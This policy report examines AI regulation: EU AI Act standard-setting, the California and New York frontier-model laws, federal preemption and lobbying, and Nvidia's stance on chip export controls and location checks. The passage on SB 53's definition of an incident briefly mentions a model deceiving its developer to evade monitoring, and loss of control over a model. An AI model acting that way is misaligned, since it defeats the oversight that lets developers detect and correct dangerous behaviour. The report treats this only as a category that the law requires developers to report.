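JTC 21 drew on existing international standards. In late 2024 more than a third of its drafts closely resembled standards from the global bodies ISO and IEC. A Huawei vice-president chaired their AI committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups.

The largest dispute was over ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European standard. An expert who sits on both committees said the US and large technology companies pushed hard to use 42001 for the Act's quality management duty. A company already following it would have had little left to do, while its rivals would have had to pay to catch up. There was also a respectable argument for using it, since a single worldwide standard saves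 exporters of any size from doing the work twice.

The dispute was over the word "risk", which means risk to the organisation in ISO/IEC 42001 and risk to people's health, safety and rights in the AI Act. Under the ISO meaning, the maker of the hiring software could weigh the harm to rejected women against its own lost sales. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The large companies did not get what they wanted on this point, and a major reason must be that the Commission can refuse to cite a standard. The dispute also delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

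The United States has no counterpart to citation in the Official Journal. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, writes its own voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, and develops methods for testing AI. Following this guidance gives a company no presumption that it complies with a federal AI law. When NIST formed a consortium on AI safety in February 2024, the more than 200 members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

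NIST isn't neutral internationally. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) lists trustworthy testing among its aims, but also expanding "U.S. AI dominance" and American leadership in global standards. US companies that want Europe to stay close to international standards therefore have their government's support in shaping those standards.

This work settles little for frontier models, because the Commission's request to JTC 21 concerns high-risk systems. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) finds significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it, and who should do it.

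### Two court rulings and a complaint

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about defective building stone in Ireland, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. The Court relied on the Commission's control over the process, including the fact that the Commission carried out "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies and checked the final draft before citing it.

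If standards are law, people should be able to read them without paying. But CEN and CENELEC's national members sell them. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for several standards, and it refused. In March 2024 the Court ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose them.

The ruling helps people read a finished standard but does little for anyone who wants to know how it was made. The Commission holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It says it must normally refuse access to such papers to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman,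 Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants.

Anjinho was investigating Corporate Europe Observatory's July 2025 complaint, which was separate from the one about the consultants on the code of practice. The decision came on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press for more open procedures and made several suggestions. The decision does not establish that the committee is balanced, and the committee's membership remains unpublished.

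### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025, then by August 2026, when the high-risk duties were to begin. Slides published by the Council of the EU projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures that the two bodies adopted in October 2025 to speed up the work.

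Companies could fairly complain that they were about to face duties whose details nobody had written. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other help.

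Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay but set fixed dates. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. For uses such as hiring and education, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

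For some products the delay will last much longer. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The hiring software could therefore go on sale in November 2027 and stay on sale for years without meeting them.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. It extended simplified quality management from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones, reducing the fixed costs that are hardest for them to bear. It gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, which covers many Google and OpenAI products. It also requires the Commission to request standards that let a manufacturer meet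 the AI Act and older product laws together.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 to keep the work at the global level. They offered no proof, and there are more ordinary explanations. The committee had never written standards for fundamental rights before, and when the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their detail, scope and how they fitted together. Still, companies that helped write the standards gained from the delay. The Commission's proposal would have strengthened the incentive to delay by making the start date depend on the committee's progress. Fixed dates weaken that incentive, though another missed deadline would give companies the same argument in 2027.

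EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard written for the Act. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026. It sets requirements for the management system of a company that provides AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal, and it has applied since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). A separate standard covers risk management, including what is "acceptable".

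A government fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité reports 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in preparation. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, but these do not specify how accurate a company's system must be. The logging standard was still a draft in July. The cybersecurity standard went to public enquiry in May, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as its publication date, less than eleven months before the first high-risk duties begin.

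## State laws, federal preemption and campaign money in the United States

California and New York were writing company safety frameworks into law while the EU was postponing parts of its AI Act. Congress has passed no comparable statute, and much of the lobbying since 2025 has been about whether it should stop the states from regulating AI.

### SB 1047 and the changes companies asked for

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. He presented it as a way to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The bill went well beyond those commitments. Before training a model, a developer had to have the ability to shut it down, according to the final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). The developer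 also needed a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The bill forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

An earlier draft of California's *SB 1047* would have created a Frontier Model Division that could charge fees. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener, offering to support the bill if the legislature removed the division and most provisions for enforcement before harm occurred. It also asked the legislature to delete two sections on computing power, one requiring operators of large computing clusters to check their customers and the other requiring uniform public prices.

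In August the legislature replaced the division with a nine-member board whose members could not have a financial interest in a regulated company. It limited the largest fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and it lowered the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". It also deleted the pricing section, so the final text skips from section 22604 to 22606. Wiener acknowledged accepting several of Anthropic's amendments. The legislature kept the customer checks, although Anthropic had argued that they duplicated federal requirements. Deleting both sections would have helped Amazon and Google, two cloud providers that had invested in Anthropic.

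Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier models and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Google and Meta opposed it too. The state Senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), but the final Senate vote was 30 to 9 (Kris Yotam's wiki, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). Opposition grew even as the bill became milder. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

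### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year later. Its official sponsors were three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53, using the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), and with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

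| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million for one model | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Testing | Compulsory before release; no release at unreasonable risk | Company describes its own tests and publishes summaries | As SB 53 |
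| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | None | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; state can sue for damages | No new duty of care | No new duty of care |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
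| Large computing clusters | Must check customers and be able to cut them off | No duties | No duties |

For a model that cost $200 million in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first harmful violation and $60 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million regardless of the model's size.

The definition of an incident changed at least as much as the deadline. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer has no duty to report a theft to California until it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens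 outside a test designed to provoke it.

An earlier version of SB 53 included outside audits, but the legislature dropped them in September 2025 when it added the revenue threshold. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for, as the law lets California's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, but only for incident reporting. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

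The main cuts to New York's RAISE Act came after the legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 had no revenue test. It covered any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. After lobbying by the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling the bill back, according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). Her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the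 original in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But New York will also have a specialised office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Large developers must file a disclosure naming their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine them $1,000 a day for a missing or false filing, according to PolicyRisk. The fines are trivial for Google, but the rulemaking power could matter a great deal because it lets New York tighten its requirements without passing another law.

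### The duties that cloud providers escaped

SB 1047 was the only one of these bills to regulate companies that rent out computing power. It defined a computing cluster as a set of connected machines capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 chips running at 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, or fewer if one counts less precise arithmetic, which runs faster. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

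When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the power for. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. Penalties would have been capped at $50,000 for a first violation and at $10 million in total for related violations.

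These checks would have given California a source of information about large training runs besides the developers themselves, at little cost to the large cloud providers. SB 53 left them out, which removed the state's only way of learning about a developer that had not come forward.

### Which companies the thresholds catch

SB 1047 combined a computing threshold with a cost threshold, so its reach depended on the price of chips. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million and the bill would have covered the model, but at $1 an hour it costs $69 million and the bill would not have covered an equally capable model.

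SB 53 has no cost test. Its revenue test counts a company's affiliates, so a rich parent can't avoid the law by housing its AI work in a small subsidiary. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic exceed both thresholds. The revenue test matters more for a company like Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without a product to sell. If such a company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, it must publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. It also doesn't face the $1 million fine, because the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

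Nvidia's revenue is far above the law's minimum, but its models must also pass the computing threshold. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text). For Nemotron-4 340B, that is 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion, or about 1.8 × 10^25, less than a fifth of the threshold. The chips Nvidia sells to other developers don't count. The same formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024. None of the three bills would have covered it based on computing power.

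A computing threshold is a crude measure of danger, and a revenue threshold measures only whether a company can afford to comply. The legislators who passed SB 53 acknowledged in its text that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

### Can a company write its own law?

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If a company's framework promises an outside test before every major release and the company skips one, California's attorney general can now sue for up to $1 million. A company also violates the law if it makes a materially false statement about following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

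A company that deletes the promise before it skips the test does not break the law, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic removed a security requirement eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. That would probably have been lawful under these terms, though the company would have had to publish its reasons.

Supporters can fairly claim that this gives promises a force that the White House pledges lacked. Developers must have a framework that covers ten listed topics and keep it public, and employees who work on these risks can report violations without losing their jobs. The law also applies to developers that have done less voluntarily. According to its preamble, major developers already publish frameworks as "an industry best practice", but not all of them report consistently.

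Critics can reply that companies choose almost everything that matters. The text requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" thresholds, safeguards and outside testing, but doesn't set a minimum for any of them. Companies that promise less have fewer promises to break, which gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to leave their more ambitious promises in separate voluntary documents.

Both readings are right about part of the law. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety commitments until they change them, but it lets them choose the level of safety. SB 1047 was much stronger on this point because a company's protocol also had to satisfy the duty of reasonable care, and a court could compare its quality with the protocols of similar developers. The state's first annual summary of incidents, which could help show how well SB 53 works in practice, isn't due until January 2027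 and will be anonymised.

### From a ten-year ban to a three-year trade

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium on 1 July. Supporters then tried to add preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, to the annual defence bill, but failed again. The bill that Congress passed in December dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

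President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws. Because a president cannot repeal a state statute, the order relied on a federal task force to sue states and a threat to withhold broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later (National Law Review). By October 2026, Illinois also had a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

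The next attempt at preemption came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed a three-year suspension of state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In exchange, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax, and undergo an audit every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

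House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it harmful overall. Weighing the draft this way seems reasonable, because its audits went beyond anything California or New York requires, but states would have lost the power to respond if the federal rules proved weak.

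On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The bill still aimed to prevent a patchwork of state rules by setting uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

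SB 53 has its own preemption clause, which overrides any rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that a California city or county has adopted since January 2025.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

In May 2026 Semafor reported that OpenAI was pushing for state-level regulation, and that the White House had approved the effort despite the order threatening states. It also reported that OpenAI supported a planned federal order on AI oversight, which Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to put on hold. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

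A blueprint that OpenAI published on 2 June proposes that Congress adopt the shared core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, build on it, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". Because the three state laws are similar, companies subject to them can offer Congress a template whose terms they already know how to meet.

The blueprint would also require more than state laws do. Large developers would need an annual outside audit, and the most capable models would need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, before release. But CAISI could not block a model's release, and the developer could proceed without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. For example, if five companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI had 30 days and staff for only two evaluations, three of the models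 could be released without an evaluation.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, focuses on this weakness, which is that the requirement would constrain developers least when the evaluator was busiest. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, and points out that disclosure and later lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe. Khan also questions why companies should hire certified private auditors, an industry that barely exists, when there are only about five frontier developers and the government could assess them itself.

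Khan's other main worry is that states could lose their laws before the federal system works. Congress could preempt state laws with a single clause, but methods for measuring loss of control or self-improving AI may take years to develop. OpenAI's text places preemption after the framework is "in place", so this is more a warning about what Congress might enact than an objection to what OpenAI wrote. A more direct objection is that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures. Even a neutral statute could then favour the industry, because the choice of benchmark determines what counts as dangerous.

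Some of the blueprint's provisions don't obviously help OpenAI. It rejects blanket protection from liability for severe harms and describes the state laws as a foundation to build on. But OpenAI has retreated from supporting licensing, which would let a regulator block powerful models. It openly advocated licensing them in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### Money for the 2026 elections

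Two networks of political committees formed over this dispute. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. It favours a single national framework. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta separately set aside about $65 million for state elections.

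On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future and Meta together committed about eight times as much. These sums date from early in the campaign and mix pledges with payments, so they are not final totals.

The donors' policy positions fit their business interests fairly closely. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many start-ups, some of which would have to meet state rules if they grew. Meta has published open-weight models, which make it hard to meet duties that continue after release. Anthropic already does much of what the laws it supports require, so it would pay less to comply than a competitor starting from nothing. Its concern about safety may still be sincere, as may Brockman's preference for national rules.

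Super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections, must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. A non-profit such as Public First Action generally does not have to, and the public knows about Anthropic's gift to the group because Anthropic announced it.

Committees' win rates are poor evidence of what their money achieved. House members who seek re-election usually win more than 90% of the time, so a committee that backs mostly sitting members can claim a 90% success rate without changing any result. A better test would look at close races and at what the winners then did about AI. The overall election result did not favour preemption, although voters had many other reasons for their choice. Democrats won back Congress and take over in January 2027. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that industry leaders were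 already bracing for that prospect in October. Spending on AI in the 2028 campaign is likely to far exceed that of 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer.

### Three proposals before Congress

By 4 December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

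Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version, has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before companies release an advanced model, much as the Trump administration now does in practice. Both bills rely on independent verification organisations to examine models. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which promotes such organisations, praised the FRONTIER Act and called for a competitive market of verifiers, according to Capitol Releases. This would spare the government from hiring scarce experts, but verifiers competing for developers' business would have a reason to be lenient.

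The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release and before internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and Maloy wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

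Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the "inputs" used to develop them. Those inputs would presumably include computing power. If so, Nvidia and the cloud providers have more at stake in this proposal than in any other, because it would limit how much computing power developers could buy from them.

The companies' June proposals show their positions most clearly. Khan notes that Anthropic asked for a regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. All three bills fit that request but conflict with OpenAI's blueprint on the power to block deployment and on preemption. OpenAI's leaders have since called for standards that keep people in control of the future, which is compatible with all three bills but doesn't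 commit the company to supporting any of them. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) of being glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

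## Nvidia and the rules on AI chips

The American government controlled exports of AI chips before it had rules on frontier models. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia's own safety framework covers its models but not its chip sales, so government rules are the main restraint on those sales, which earn the company nearly all its money.

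### Why governments control chips

AI chips are easier to control than model weights or research ideas. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, whereas anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can easily copy them, and ideas spread through papers and conversation. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, which require specialised factories and a scarce type of memory. A developer may need tens of thousands of them to train a frontier model. A limit on chips can therefore restrain developers that would never sign a pledge or answer to a Californian court. It can also hinder beneficial uses, because hospitals and weapons programmes can use the same chips.

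Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that, or about 93%. The gross margin was 74.8%, so Nvidia had about $750 million left from each $1 billion of sales after production costs. A blocked order costs Nvidia that income unless another customer buys the chips.

When Nvidia can't sell a chip in China, another customer will often buy it, because demand currently exceeds supply. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter while assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Export controls on China therefore cost Nvidia less today than the size of the Chinese market suggests. Nvidia worries more about later years, when chips may be plentiful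 and Chinese developers may have moved to Huawei's chips and the software written for them.

The same filing shows that "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of the quarter's revenue. These companies want as many chips as Nvidia can make, and they have lobbied against Nvidia on some export rules.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended chip controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo would have remained barred. Most other countries, including India and Singapore, would each have been limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. A large American cloud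 provider could have won approval to build in these countries, but could have placed no more than 7% of its computing power in any one of them.

Nvidia called the rule misguided and said officials had drafted it in secret. It argued that the quotas would push foreign buyers towards other suppliers without making the United States safer. Microsoft objected to the quotas too, but wanted to keep the security standards for data centres. Lisa Su, the head of Nvidia's rival AMD, told the Senate in May 2025 that export controls mattered for national security, but that countries would turn to other technology if they could not get America's.

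Anthropic supported the rule but wanted parts of it tightened. Buyers could order up to about 1,700 chips without a licence, and Anthropic asked for a lower limit because smugglers could split a large purchase into small ones. It also said smugglers had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy bump and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" and said American companies should focus on innovation.

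The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The companies' positions on the rule had closely matched their business interests. Nvidia and AMD would have lost sales, and Microsoft would have lost freedom over where to build. Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers, so the rule would have done it little harm and might have held back its rivals. Anthropic has also argued for years that powerful AI is dangerous in the hands of authoritarian governments, so it had both commercial and safety reasons to support the rule.

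### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

Later in 2025, Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist.

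If Nvidia was right about its customers, no American buyer would have been waiting to claim the chips, and the duty would have meant little more than paperwork and delay. But delay can be expensive, because a foreign customer cannot easily plan a data centre around an order that an American company may take over at the last moment.

Microsoft publicly endorsed the bill, and Anthropic also supported it. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that it supported the bill too. Microsoft had opposed the diffusion rule's quotas, which limited where it could use its chips, but this bill would help it get more chips. Stigler's theory would predict this split between a seller that wants every customer and a buyer that wants fewer competitors for scarce supplies.

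In early December 2025 Huang met President Trump and, separately, Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors (Fortune, 2025). One senator said afterwards that Huang was not the person to ask for objective advice on selling to China (Brown, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*). Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill that month. In a statement on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused Huang of lobbying to block the act. Nvidia wanted it left out, but White House officials had also opposed it, so it is hard to say how much the company's lobbying achieved.

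The same month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China and that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds. A January 2026 rule let officials consider licences case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The rule also capped a seller's shipments of each chip to China at half its shipments of that chip to American customers, which was part of the idea behind the GAIN AI Act.

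AMD and Nvidia both gained from this change. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The 25% share also gives the government a financial interest in the sales, since it would collect $250 million on sales of $1 billion. The officials who grant the licences answer to the president, who negotiated the payment.

### How a location check works

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop buyers from diverting chips after a lawful sale. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The options include inspections, written assurances from companies and location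 signals ("pings"), according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

For a ping, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, which proves that this particular chip answered. The server measures how long the round trip took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and half the time goes on each direction, so after a round trip of t milliseconds the chip can be no farther away than

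d = 200 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out China, whose southern coast is about 2,000 km away. A reply after 25 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 2,500 km, so the chip could be in China. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. Servers in several cities can narrow the area down further.

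A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. The formula is most vulnerable to radio links because radio waves travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious checker would use that speed, which raises the limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km.

The method has more serious problems than imprecision. It shows roughly where a chip is when it responds, but not who is using it or for what. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if a Chinese developer were renting it over the internet. A chip that doesn't respond may be in Shenzhen, broken, or not yet unpacked. And anyone who managed to extract the secret key could have a computer near the server respond in the chip's place.

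Inspections can find chips that are switched off, but Rehman points out that the bill calls only for "periodic" ones. If the dates are predictable, a smuggler has time to borrow replacements or return the missing machines. Commerce could address this by ordering inspections at short notice.

### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

On 5 August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement opposing back doors (hidden ways into a chip) and kill switches (ways to disable it remotely). Nvidia said that its chips had neither and should not have them. Some American politicians and analysts were calling for such controls, and a few days earlier China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip already contained them.

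Reber's main argument was that a secret way into a chip is a security flaw that hackers and hostile states can also find. Chips of the same design may run in hospitals, banks and power networks, and a hardware flaw is hard to repair after the sale. Reber cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious weaknesses. Reber considered tools such as remote tracking of a lost phone different because the owner chooses to use them.

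The commercial argument is that foreign customers will avoid chips they suspect the US government can monitor or switch off. In May 2025, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and called the export controls a failure. If Chinese developers switch permanently to Huawei, Nvidia loses a market and the United States loses some of its influence over the chips they use.

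The security argument is strong against a kill switch, because an attacker who gained control of one could shut down data centres around the world. It is weaker against a location check, because a chip can sign a number without accepting commands to stop working or reveal a customer's data, though the signing code could still contain mistakes. The Chip Security Act doesn't require new hardware either, because inspections also meet its requirements. The fear of losing markets to Huawei is reasonable in the long run, but Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year while its Chinese business shrank.

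Nvidia's engineers also seem to have been less doubtful than its trade association. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in an MIT Technology Review interview, cited by Newsroom America, that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. The account therefore depends on the memory of a politician who wants the bill to pass, though Nvidia's later products support it.

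In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data-centre operators monitor and locate their chips. Nvidia would not say at the time whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location partly from signal delays. When it announced a wider compliance programme on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

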